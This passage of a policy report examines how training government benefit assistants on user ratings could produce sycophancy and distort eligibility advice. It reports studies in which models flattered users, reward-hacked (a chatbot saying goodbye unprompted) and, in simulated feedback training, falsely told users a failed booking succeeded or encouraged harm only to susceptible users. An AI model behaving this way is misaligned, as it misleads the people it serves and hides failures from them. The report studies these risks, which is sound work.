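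Professional duty may also explain why the trained clinicians usually withheld antibiotics, even though prescribing them was associated with slightly better ratings. A model trained only on ratings has no comparable restraint unless its developers add one. It also has no license to lose, so any penalty would have to fall on the supplier or the agency.

Assistants are easier to inspect than human staff, though. New York had to send undercover auditors to its stations, but an agency that saves its assistant's conversations could check thousands of answers against the official rules. GSA would first have to start saving America.gov's conversations.

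## What does training on user ratings do to a language model?

Doctors and vehicle inspectors had to work out for themselves what brought good ratings or repeat customers. With a language model, developers automate that search, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As in the heating allowance example, a reward model learns to predict ratings, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. People can also rate answers by choosing between two responses to the same question. Developers penalize drift from the original model because the reward model was trained only on ratings of ordinary answers and may give high scores to strange ones.

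The main worry is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true.

### How a small preference grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the standard training objective, a more exact version of the earlier formula. For each question x, training looks for the model π that maximizes:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

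Here y is an answer from the new model, and r(x, y) is the rating that the reward model predicts for it. The new model π is a set of probabilities, one for each possible answer, and π₀ is the original model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model has drifted. To calculate it, take each of the new model's answers, find how many times likelier that answer has become, and average the logarithms. The result is zero if nothing has changed. As before, β sets the price of drift. (Shapira and colleagues write this price as 1/β, so their β runs the other way.)

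The objective has an exact solution. The new model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If the only choice is between a pleasing answer and a correct but unwelcome one, this becomes:

new odds of the pleasing answer = old odds × e^(gap ÷ β)

A small gap between the two predicted ratings can have a large effect. Suppose people compare the two answers side by side and 55 percent prefer the pleasing one. Bradley–Terry, the usual reward model for comparisons, converts that preference into a gap of log(55 ÷ 45), or about 0.2. If the original model gave the pleasing answer half the time and β is 0.1, the trained model gives it 88 percent of the time.

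| Raters who prefer the pleasing answer | Share of pleasing answers after training, β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% |

When β is 1, the model gives each answer as often as raters prefer it. When β is lower, the model exaggerates their preference, because the objective rewards giving the higher-scoring answer every time. In the heating allowance example, where the predicted ratings were 0.8 for yes and 0.4 for no, a β of 0.1 would raise the share of residents told yes from 50 to 98 percent. One round of simple imitation raised it only to 67 percent.

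Developers can get a similar effect without changing the model. In best-of-N sampling, the assistant drafts several answers and shows the user the one with the highest predicted rating. If each draft is equally likely to be pleasing or correct, and pleasing drafts always score even slightly higher, then with four drafts the user sees a pleasing answer 94 percent of the time.

By the same math, training makes correct answers more common when raters prefer them. When raters prefer a pleasing but wrong answer, training does less damage if the original model rarely gives it. If the original model gave that answer only 1 percent of the time, the training that produced 88 percent above would produce about 7 percent. Wrong answers would be seven times as common as before, but most users would still get the right one.

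Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favor agreeing with the user. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

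They also suspect, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own questions, because people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that share it. If they are right, resident ratings would be a worse training signal than the judgments of paid raters, since residents would nearly always be rating answers to their own questions.

### Evidence from paid raters

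In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

All five assistants had learned from human feedback, but that doesn't show that the feedback was to blame. So the researchers examined 15,000 pairs of answers from a set that Anthropic had used for training, in which people had marked the answer they preferred. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as how truthful or empathetic they were, and a statistical model estimated how well each feature predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. People also favored truthful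 answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chances of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. But a 6-point advantage is slightly larger than the one in the middle row of the table.

The team then wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions and scored them with the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2. A persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception scored higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45 percent of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters did not hold the misconceptions, and they could not look anything up.

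In practice, training had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly praised work that users said they liked and repeated users' mistakes about who had written a poem. But best-of-N sampling with the same reward model made a different model less likely to repeat such mistakes or adopt users' wrong answers. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

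Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, found a clearer exception. They asked models to comment on poems, sometimes adding that the user liked or disliked the poem, and measured how far the comments followed the user's opinion. Starling, an open model trained with reinforcement learning, was only slightly more sycophantic than the model it started from. Best-of-N sampling with Starling's reward model reduced sycophancy.

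Starling's reward model was trained entirely on AI-generated preferences. When Papadatos and Freedman switched to UltraRM, which was trained on both human and AI preferences, best-of-N sampling increased sycophancy. This fits the idea that the bias comes from human raters and not from the training method. But UltraRM is also larger, and the researchers suggest that Starling's reward model may have been too small to learn this bias.

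### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how this happened.

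The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had reason to think this would help, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it now believes that this and other changes, such as fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

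Ratings also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The results looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to confirm this. It released the model on the strength of the user results, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

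An agency could easily repeat this mistake by comparing models on their ratings. If users rate agreeable answers higher, the more agreeable model will look better. GDS's check of factual accuracy at least doesn't depend on what users like.

The case is weaker as evidence that thumbs ratings cause sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish results for the same update without the thumbs data. In its first statement, quoted in the community forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed a broader cause, too much attention to "short-term feedback".

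### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Meta ran the controlled comparison missing from OpenAI's account. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. About one reply in 1,000 gets a heart. The researchers built a set of a million replies, 100,000 of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict how likely a reply is to get one.

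They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much the predicted hearts counted. They also rewarded all three for safety and helpfulness, using separate reward models based on expert annotators' judgments. Finally, they released the chatbots to real users, who sent each version at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight (0.1) | Heavy weight (0.3) |
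|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The training led people to give more hearts. The heavily weighted version received about 280 extra hearts per million replies, a rise too large to be chance. The true rise for the moderate version could be anywhere from about 1 to 19 percent.

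The helpfulness scores fell even though helpfulness was still part of the training. The paper's introduction describes the 28 percent increase as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16 percent drop in helpfulness. These scores are a reward model's predictions, so they don't show how many more replies were wrong.

Replies also became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and the chatbot began ending conversations unprompted. People often leave a heart when they say goodbye, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have one. The reward model learned this association, and the heavily weighted chatbot sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to a user who hadn't asked to leave. Engineers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score through a feature that merely tends to accompany good ratings.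 Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions, which would be a serious problem for an assistant that needs to know someone's income or age before it can answer.

The reward model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because users rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. The researchers tried removing such cases from the data, which helped little, and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. A correct "you don't qualify" could also get a low score, and a safety reward designed to catch harmful content probably wouldn't offset it.

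Heart reactions are a more unusual signal than thumbs-up ratings. People gave hearts mostly in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and training on them brought the biggest gains in role-play and relationship support. A model trained on ratings of tax answers would probably learn different habits, such as saying goodbye less often.

### Different answers for susceptible users

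Models may learn worse habits than sycophancy from ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They used a method that learns directly from the ratings, without a reward model, and repeated the cycle of conversations, ratings and training several times.

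In one scenario, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. The simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often told them that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In another scenario, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the assistant began to provide it. The original model almost never behaved this way, but the behavior appeared within a few rounds of training.

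The researchers then made the therapy scenario more realistic by having only 2 percent of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from descriptions of their character, such as being gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else sensible advice. This happened even when the descriptions did not call these users gullible.

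Average scores would hide such behavior. After training in which 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model did no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Google expects America.gov to help 100 million people, and 2 percent of them would be 2 million.

Two attempted remedies were disappointing. Mixing in examples of safe behavior did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training helped in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, it stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

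The researchers simulated the users and designed them to reward bad answers, so the experiment shows what training on such ratings can do, but not how often real people would give them. The booking scenario is the easiest to imagine happening with real people, because its users didn't have to be gullible. They rated the answer before they could find out that it was false, as residents do when they ask about eligibility.

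### Do people rate sycophantic answers higher?

All of this depends on people preferring the pleasing answer, a question researchers have mostly skipped, according to Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*. None of the sycophancy measurements they reviewed examined how people perceive the behavior. Most only checked whether a model changed its answer after a user stated an opinion or challenged it. Batzner and colleagues suggest calling this "agreeableness bias" unless a study also examines how people perceive it.

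*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people rated a sycophantic model's responses 9 percent higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's, and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one, well above the one-third expected by chance. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

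Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared accuracy and approval for the same assistants. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. One had no extra instructions, and the others were told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, to be gently sycophantic or to be strongly sycophantic. They then challenged each version repeatedly on factual questions. The accuracy-first version finished with 82 percent of its answers correct, the version without extra instructions with 60 percent and the strongly sycophantic version with 9 percent.

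Separately, 200 people each discussed topics such as the four-day week with one of the four versions. They were less satisfied with the accuracy-first version than with the ordinary one (an average of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41), and rated it less respectful and less trustworthy. The experiment can't show that people prefer wrong answers, because they discussed matters of opinion and may have disliked the assistant's tone, which the instructions changed along with its willingness to disagree.

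The ordinary version's 60 percent also suggests newer models still have the problem. Without special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated views 72 to 80 percent of the time on three sets of questions where an unbiased model would average 50 percent.

But more sycophancy did not bring better ratings. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in satisfaction, respect or trust between the ordinary version and the two sycophantic ones. In Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people made decisions on matters such as investments and charitable giving, sometimes after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot already favored whatever the person was leaning toward. When the researchers instructed it to do so more strongly, people rated it less useful and less enjoyable. The researchers also sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other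 models from 17 companies and found no sign that sycophancy was increasing over time.

These experiments suggest that people give lower ratings to an assistant that is less agreeable than they are used to, but soon tire of extra flattery. Training on ratings might therefore leave an ordinary model about as sycophantic as it was, and undo a developer's efforts to reduce sycophancy. That would be a milder problem than a model that grows more sycophantic with every round of training. OpenAI's small user test is a reason not to rely on this limit, since those users liked a model that the company soon had to withdraw.

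Thumbs ratings from real conversations can also fail to reflect harm to the user. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined ratings of Anthropic's Claude in conversations where its replies risked distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. These conversations got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that the user's values or actions had actually been distorted, but still above average when there were signs that the user's beliefs about reality had been. A likely reason is that people can come to regret an action but don't notice when a belief they have accepted is false.

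People who know the subject can notice sycophancy. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from a forum about ChatGPT. Some users had detected sycophancy by proposing ideas they knew to be bad, or by putting the same question to another chatbot. Many found the flattery irritating, while others, including people who were isolated or dealing with trauma, wanted the affirmation. Forum members who post about chatbots are probably better at spotting sycophancy than most residents, and a person who doesn't know the benefit rules can't easily invent a wrong answer to test the assistant.

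### How a government assistant might respond to training

None of these studies trained or tested a government assistant, and the effect of training on ratings could be smaller or larger for one. An assistant that reads the official page before answering should start out giving the correct answer most of the time. By the formula above, training would change little when the page is clear. It would have more effect when the rules are ambiguous or depend on facts the resident hasn't given, because the original model would be less certain.

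The sycophancy tests also mostly involve users who state an opinion or challenge an answer. Someone who asks "Can I claim this?" is expressing a hope rather than a belief, and may accept a no without arguing. It is not known whether ratings would teach a model to respond to hopes the way it responds to opinions.

A small service may not have enough ratings to train a model this way. Meta used 100,000 hearts, whereas people asked Canada's AI Answers only 3,222 questions in its largest trial. If 5 percent of those questions had led to a rating, there would have been about 160 ratings. A reward model fitted to so few examples would mostly learn coincidences, such as a polite phrase that happened to appear in several well-liked answers. America.gov could collect enough ratings much sooner, if GSA kept the rated conversations.

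## How would eligibility advice be distorted?

An assistant can wrongly tell someone that they qualify for a benefit (a false yes) or that they don't (a false no). If people rate good news higher than bad news, training on their ratings should produce more false yeses and fewer false nos.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people ask whether they can claim a benefit, and 400 of them are eligible. They rate the answer before any official decision. Of those told yes, 85 percent approve of the answer, whether or not it is correct, because they can't yet tell. Of those told no, 45 percent approve. The numbers are illustrative, though the 40-point gap is close to the one between British disability claimants who won and those who lost.

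One assistant is right 95 percent of the time with both eligible and ineligible people. A more lenient one tells every eligible person and half of the ineligible people that they qualify.

| Per 1,000 people | Accurate assistant | Lenient assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible, told yes | 380 | 400 |
| Eligible, told no (false no) | 20 | 0 |
| Not eligible, told no | 570 | 300 |
| Not eligible, told yes (false yes) | 30 | 300 |
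| Correct answers | 95% | 70% |
| Approval | 61% | 73% |

The lenient assistant makes six times as many mistakes and earns 12 points more approval. With these rating habits, approval depends only on how many people hear yes:

approval = 45 + 40 × share of people told yes

The formula doesn't include accuracy, so an assistant that said yes to everyone would get 85 percent approval while being right 40 percent of the time. Kinder refusals would narrow the gap between the lenient and accurate assistants, but the lenient one would still score higher. If 75 percent of the people told no still approved, the lenient assistant would score 82 percent and the accurate one 79 percent.

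Training could make an accurate assistant tell many more ineligible people that they qualify. If an assistant starts by giving 5 percent of ineligible people a false yes, and the reward model predicts 0.85 for a yes and 0.45 for a no, the reinforcement learning formula from the previous section shows how far that share would rise. It would reach 7 percent with β at 1, 28 percent with β at 0.2, and 74 percent with β at 0.1.

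Now suppose that some people rate the answer after they get the official decision, and that only 10 percent of those given a false yes still approve. If p is the share of ratings that come after the decision, the average approval for a false yes is:

85 − 75p

A correct no still earns 45 percent, since the person probably never applied, so a false yes scores lower only when p is above 53 percent. The lenient assistant scores higher overall until p reaches about 57 percent, because it also pleases the 20 eligible people whom the accurate assistant turned away. Nearly all ratings from a button under a chat reply arrive within seconds, so p would be close to zero.

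Kinder refusals help more here. If correctly telling people they are ineligible earned 75 percent approval, only 13 percent of ratings would have to come after the decision.

For many real questions, the assistant doesn't know enough about the person to be sure whether they qualify. With the original numbers and 70 percent of ratings given after the decision, a yes would still earn more approval than a no for anyone with a better than 24 percent chance of qualifying. Ratings given after the decision also don't correct a wrong no if the person never applies.

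### Distortions short of a false yes

If an answer wrongly says someone is eligible, a reviewer can catch the error by comparing it with the rules. A misleading answer is harder to catch when every sentence in it is defensible. Two British organizations found answers like this when they tested GOV.UK Chat. The Government Digital Service (GDS) doesn't train the model on ratings, so ratings didn't cause these answers, but they are the kind that training on ratings might encourage.

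The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which campaigns for taxpayers who can't afford advice, told the assistant that it had a pension of £33,000 and asked whether it had to repay its winter heating payment. According to LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the reply began with a confident no, then suggested checking the threshold. But repayment depends on total taxable income, with a threshold of £35,000, so a pensioner with another £3,000 from savings or rent would have to repay. Someone who read only the first line would have left happy and misinformed, and their thumbs-up would have been indistinguishable from one for a correct answer. Training on ratings would favor whichever answer the person hoped for, whether that was yes or, as in this case, no.

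An answer can also omit conditions entirely. When the consumer group Which? asked about tax on rental income, the answer correctly gave the £1,000 tax-free allowance, the reporting limits and the registration deadline. It left out that landlords must choose between the allowance and deducting their actual expenses, and that mortgage interest isn't a simple deductible expense. A landlord who didn't know these rules would have had no reason to give the answer a lower rating.

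Vague encouragement is even harder to detect, because a statement like "You may well qualify, and it's worth applying" is never clearly false. A reviewer checking for factual errors might pass it even when the person has almost no chance, and someone hoping to qualify will hear it as a yes.

An assistant could also skip the questions it needs to ask. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) includes a test question about whether a SNAP client can deduct the cost of traveling to a medical appointment. An older client on Social Security can, but a younger adult with no disability can't. An assistant that doesn't know the client's age and health should ask, or explain both rules. A reply that only asks for more information gives the user nothing to like yet, and Meta's chatbots trained on heart reactions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. Propel's *Can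 AI agents help people apply for SNAP* illustrates what can happen when software assumes instead of asking. In a small internal test with no real applicants, AI agents filling in application forms entered wrong information and agreed to legal terms on the user's behalf.

Finally, an answer about claiming can leave out what comes afterward. People on Universal Credit have to report changes in their circumstances, and DWP's *Overpayments*, a guide for its staff, allows a £50 penalty on top of repayment if they fail to do so without a reasonable excuse. A resident who asks how to claim probably won't notice if the answer doesn't mention reporting a new job, and may not welcome a warning about repayment. They will rate the answer months before the omission harms them.

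### What official sources and refusals can prevent

GOV.UK Chat relies on official guidance and refuses to give personal advice, and both protect against bad eligibility answers. The Government Digital Service describes a routing step in which the model classifies each request before choosing how to respond. The assistant can help someone ask a clearer question, and it handles requests for advice differently from requests for information. If GOV.UK doesn't have a complete answer, the assistant gives a partial one and points to the closest guidance.

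These limits should reduce invented rules, such as an income threshold that appears in no official document. A refusal also can't wrongly tell someone that they qualify. When Which? asked how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate, the assistant refused to answer, and rephrasing the question didn't help. In one message, the assistant explained that the answer might have been unclear or misleading, or might have amounted to professional advice.

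Even with the right pages, a model can draw the wrong conclusion. LITRG asked whether someone who gives a house to their sister owes capital gains tax, and the assistant said no. But tax may be due, because the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. LITRG thought the assistant's accuracy on tax was lower than the 90 percent GDS had reported across all topics, though LITRG asked far fewer questions than GDS.

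LITRG's *Finding tax information on GOV.UK* (2026) warns that the guidance on GOV.UK, the assistant's source material, is sometimes oversimplified or wrong, and that officials sometimes change it without making clear what they changed. According to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the assistant also doesn't use the more technical manuals in which the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), explains how it interprets the law.

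It is also hard to keep information separate from advice. When the pensioner asked about their own heating payment, the assistant gave personal advice by telling them they didn't need to give the money back. Even if an assistant cites only official sources, ratings could influence which condition it mentions first, how confident its opening sentence sounds, and whether it asks about other income.

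Ratings could weaken the refusals too, since people tend to rate bad news and unanswered questions poorly. If a team used user approval to choose between versions of the routing step, it would probably pick one that classed fewer questions as requests for advice. Nothing suggests that GDS does this, though Which? points out that its app has a feedback option in a menu.

### Who pays for a wrong answer?

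When an assistant wrongly tells someone that they are eligible, the usual result is a wasted application. The person gathers documents, fills in a form and waits, and agency staff spend time on a claim that they will refuse. Some people will also have made plans that depend on the money.

The official decision normally exposes the mistake before the agency pays anything. Debt is more likely when someone already receives a benefit and asks whether a change affects it, because the payments may continue while everyone believes they are correct. This happened to a British woman known in court as K, a working single mother who cared for two disabled sons. Her Universal Credit included extra money for the younger son, on the basis that he was in full-time education, but he was also doing a type of apprenticeship that ended this entitlement. K gave DWP the details and asked several times whether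 her payments were right, and officials assured her they were. Eighteen months later, DWP told her it had overpaid her by £8,623.20.

Public Law Project, the charity that represented K, explains in its *Note on R (K) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2023) that DWP planned to start by taking a little over £50 a month from her benefit. At £50 a month, she would have taken about 14 years to repay the debt. DWP accepted that she had done nothing wrong.

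Wrong advice about tax only delays the bill. Which? warns that someone who follows a wrong answer from GOV.UK Chat still owes the tax and may face a penalty for missing a deadline or paying too little. Human-written guidance has caused the same problem. *Traps for the unwary* (Williamson, 2018) discusses a taxpayer who relied on faulty official guidance, received a penalty and had to go to a tribunal to have it cancelled.

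If an assistant wrongly tells a resident that they don't qualify, and they believe it and don't apply, they lose the benefit. They also get no decision letter and have nothing to appeal. The agency saves money and has no record of the mistake. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that some people who do apply and are wrongly refused go months without payments.

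Official decisions are an imperfect check on the assistant. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) cites an estimate that 44 percent of SNAP denials are incorrect. A denial can be incorrect because the agency gave the wrong reason or made a procedural error, so not all of those households were necessarily entitled to food benefits. But some applicants must be wrongly denied after an assistant correctly told them they were eligible. If they blamed the assistant, their ratings after the denial would count against a correct answer.

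### When can a resident rely on wrong official advice?

American law gives little help to someone who wants a benefit that an official wrongly promised. The Supreme Court case *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) concerned Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with poor eyesight who received a disability pension and drove a school bus part-time. He wanted to work overtime and asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing the pension. The office gave him a rule that Congress had replaced four years earlier, along with an outdated official form. He took the extra work, earned $19,936 in 1986 and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

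Richmond argued for estoppel, a legal rule that stops someone from going back on a statement that someone else relied on. The Court refused because the Constitution allows the Treasury to pay out money only as Congress has authorized, and Congress had not authorized a pension for someone who earned that much. The Court had reached the same result in 1947, when a government agent wrongly assured a farmer that his whole wheat crop qualified for federal insurance. It also worried that agencies might give the public less free information if they were held to every mistaken statement. It left open whether estoppel could ever work against the government in cases that don't involve a claim for public money.

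People who have already received the money may be better protected. Under the Social Security Administration's *20 CFR 404.507* (2016), the agency's own fault doesn't normally excuse someone from repaying. But *§ 404.510a. When an individual is “without fault” in an entitlement overpayment* makes an exception for a person who accepted a payment because an official source gave them wrong information about the rules. The source can be another government agency if the person reasonably thought it helped run the benefit. In these cases, the Social Security Administration waives repayment under *20 CFR 404.512* (2016). A similar rule covers people who failed to report certain events because of wrong official information.

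It isn't clear whether an AI assistant counts as an official source. The regulation's wording seems broad enough to include one, but the Social Security Administration's (2024) revised staff manual defines an official source as an employee of the agency or of another part of government. The manual is more helpful to claimants when advice omits a condition, because it treats incomplete information as misinformation. A retiree who relied on America.gov would have a reasonable argument, but would need proof of the advice, and the site reportedly saves no conversations.

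British law is harsher on Universal Credit claimants, because DWP can recover any overpayment, even one its own staff caused. Some other benefits have more protection. For example, the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG) advises that people don't have to repay housing benefit if the overpayment came from an official error they couldn't reasonably have noticed. The Upper Tribunal confirmed in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v IL (ESA)* (2025) that someone who appeals against recovery of Universal Credit can dispute only the amount. To challenge the recovery itself, they must ask DWP to waive it and, if DWP refuses, seek judicial review.

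According to CPAG (2026), DWP can consider its own conduct, including statements it made, when deciding whether to waive an overpayment. But it has hardly ever granted a waiver. In 2020–21, DWP recorded 337,000 Universal Credit overpayments that it had caused, and waived about 10.

K took her case to court and won. The judge found that DWP's assurances had given her a "legitimate expectation" that the money was hers, and that it would be unfair to take it back. According to Williams in *Overpayments and ‘legitimate expectation’*, a claimant must show that DWP made a clear and unqualified statement, that the claimant disclosed all the relevant facts, and that recovery would be unfair in the circumstances, for instance because the claimant has spent the money or passed up other options. K asked DWP only to leave the past payments alone, not to keep paying her against the rules, whereas Richmond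 was asking for payments that the law had denied him.

HMRC applies similar conditions to tax advice. Under *ADML1300*, a page of its staff manual, wrong advice binds HMRC only if the person made clear that they wanted fully considered advice and what it was for, gave all the relevant information, got an unqualified answer, acted on it and would lose out if HMRC corrected it. Applying the correct law must also be so unfair that it would be an abuse of power. *ADML1100* limits these tests to advice about a particular case, given in writing, in person or by phone, and refers questions about misleading published guidance elsewhere. A reply from GOV.UK Chat fits neither category neatly, because it answers one person's question but draws on general guidance, and GDS runs the assistant, not HMRC.

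None of these rulings involved a chatbot, but someone who relied on a chatbot would probably have a weaker case than K. The officials who reassured K had her file, while a chatbot user may type one sentence about their circumstances. GOV.UK Chat also repeatedly tells people to check the official page, so Which? thinks an AI error is unlikely to overturn a penalty. Taxation's *Help yourself* (2021) quoted another discouraging line from GOV.UK's terms at the time: "We do not publish advice on GOV.UK."

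This makes vague encouragement especially bad for residents. "You may well qualify" could get a thumbs-up and pass an accuracy check, but it is too hedged to give anyone a legitimate expectation.

Evidence may also disappear. According to Which?, GOV.UK Chat keeps a user's conversation history for 90 days and its logs for 12 months. K learned of her debt after 18 months, when both would have been gone. LITRG recommends keeping a dated copy or screenshot of official guidance, which may at least help someone argue against a penalty. People who are still uncertain about a tax question after reading the guidance or calling the helpline can ask for a formal answer through the service described in HMRC's *Find out about the Non-Statutory Clearance Service* (2026).

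### Would a caseworker catch the mistake?

Many people get help with benefits from charity caseworkers, who may use an AI assistant. An experienced caseworker ought to stop some wrong answers from reaching the public. Gosciak and colleagues tested this with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organizations in Los Angeles. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. Experts in auditing SNAP cases had verified the correct answers, and the researchers asked the caseworkers not to use outside tools. A randomly chosen 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with every question. The researchers chose correct and incorrect suggestions in advance and had experts check them, so they could set each chatbot's accuracy at levels from 53 to 100 percent.

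| Chatbot accuracy | Caseworkers' average score |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

On average, even a poor chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy, because the questions were hard and it was right at least as often as the caseworkers were. But on questions where some participants saw a wrong suggestion, seeing one lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, from the 38 percent that caseworkers scored alone to about what they would have scored by guessing. On easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer unaided, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds.

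The caseworkers also couldn't tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between how accurate they thought their chatbot was and how accurate it really was was close to zero, at 0.04. They reported following its suggestions about 70 percent of the time, and the researchers found that caseworkers with better chatbots did not agree with them significantly more or less often than those with worse ones. Even with a perfect chatbot, caseworkers got only 65 percent of the hard questions right because they sometimes rejected correct suggestions.

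The lenient assistant in the worked example was right 70 percent of the time, which would put it in the experiment's bottom group of chatbots. The accurate one, at 95 percent, would fall between the top two groups. Training that turned the accurate assistant into the lenient one might therefore lower caseworkers' accuracy by 16 to 19 percentage points, with little change in their opinions of the chatbot. This is a rough comparison, since the experiment's wrong suggestions weren't all false yeses.

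The setting was artificial in other ways. Caseworkers at their desks can look things up or call a colleague, and they reported that only about half of the questions resembled their daily work. More than a third failed an attention check, though the researchers suspect this reflects how stretched caseworkers really are. Residents weren't tested, but they usually know less about the rules, so they would probably miss at least as many errors. Wrong suggestions are still common enough to matter, since the best model on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) scored 77 percent on SNAP questions in October.

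### Could leaning toward yes do some good?

Many people who could get benefits never apply, and the process puts some of them off. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), SNAP applicants described unclear instructions and caseworkers who interpreted the same policy differently. Gosciak and colleagues note that many people benefit from outreach and encouragement. Code for America's *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits* recommends that chatbots use a warm tone and offer help proactively, and notes that people in one program may automatically meet conditions for another. If ratings made an assistant more likely to tell people they qualify, it might bring in some people a cautious assistant would turn away.

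The worked example gives a rough estimate of whether lenient advice leaves residents better off. The lenient assistant gives 20 fewer false nos than the accurate one, but 270 more false yeses. Suppose that everyone follows the advice, the benefit is worth £1,000, and a failed application costs the person £50 in time and trouble. The 20 extra successful claims are then worth £20,000 and the 270 extra failed ones cost £13,500, so residents as a group are better off with the less accurate assistant, before counting the agency's costs. If a failed application costs £100, they are worse off.

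The reply is therefore a good one for new claims that are easy to make and carry no risk of debt. But it is a reason to encourage people to apply, which an assistant can do without telling them they qualify. If a benefit is worth £1,000 and applying costs £50, it is worth applying with any chance of success above 5 percent. An assistant could tell someone with a 10 percent chance that they probably don't qualify, name the condition they seem not to meet, and add that applying may still be worth their time. That answer would encourage eligible people to apply without leading the others to count on the money, but it might get fewer thumbs-up than a plain yes.

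Ratings would also reward good news just as much where a bias toward it doesn't help, such as when people ask whether they must report a new job, repay a heating allowance or give up a payment because their son has started an apprenticeship. Someone who asks whether overtime will end their disability pension, as Richmond did, has little to gain from an encouraging answer and could lose months of income if it is wrong.

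## Which measures could replace or supplement ratings?

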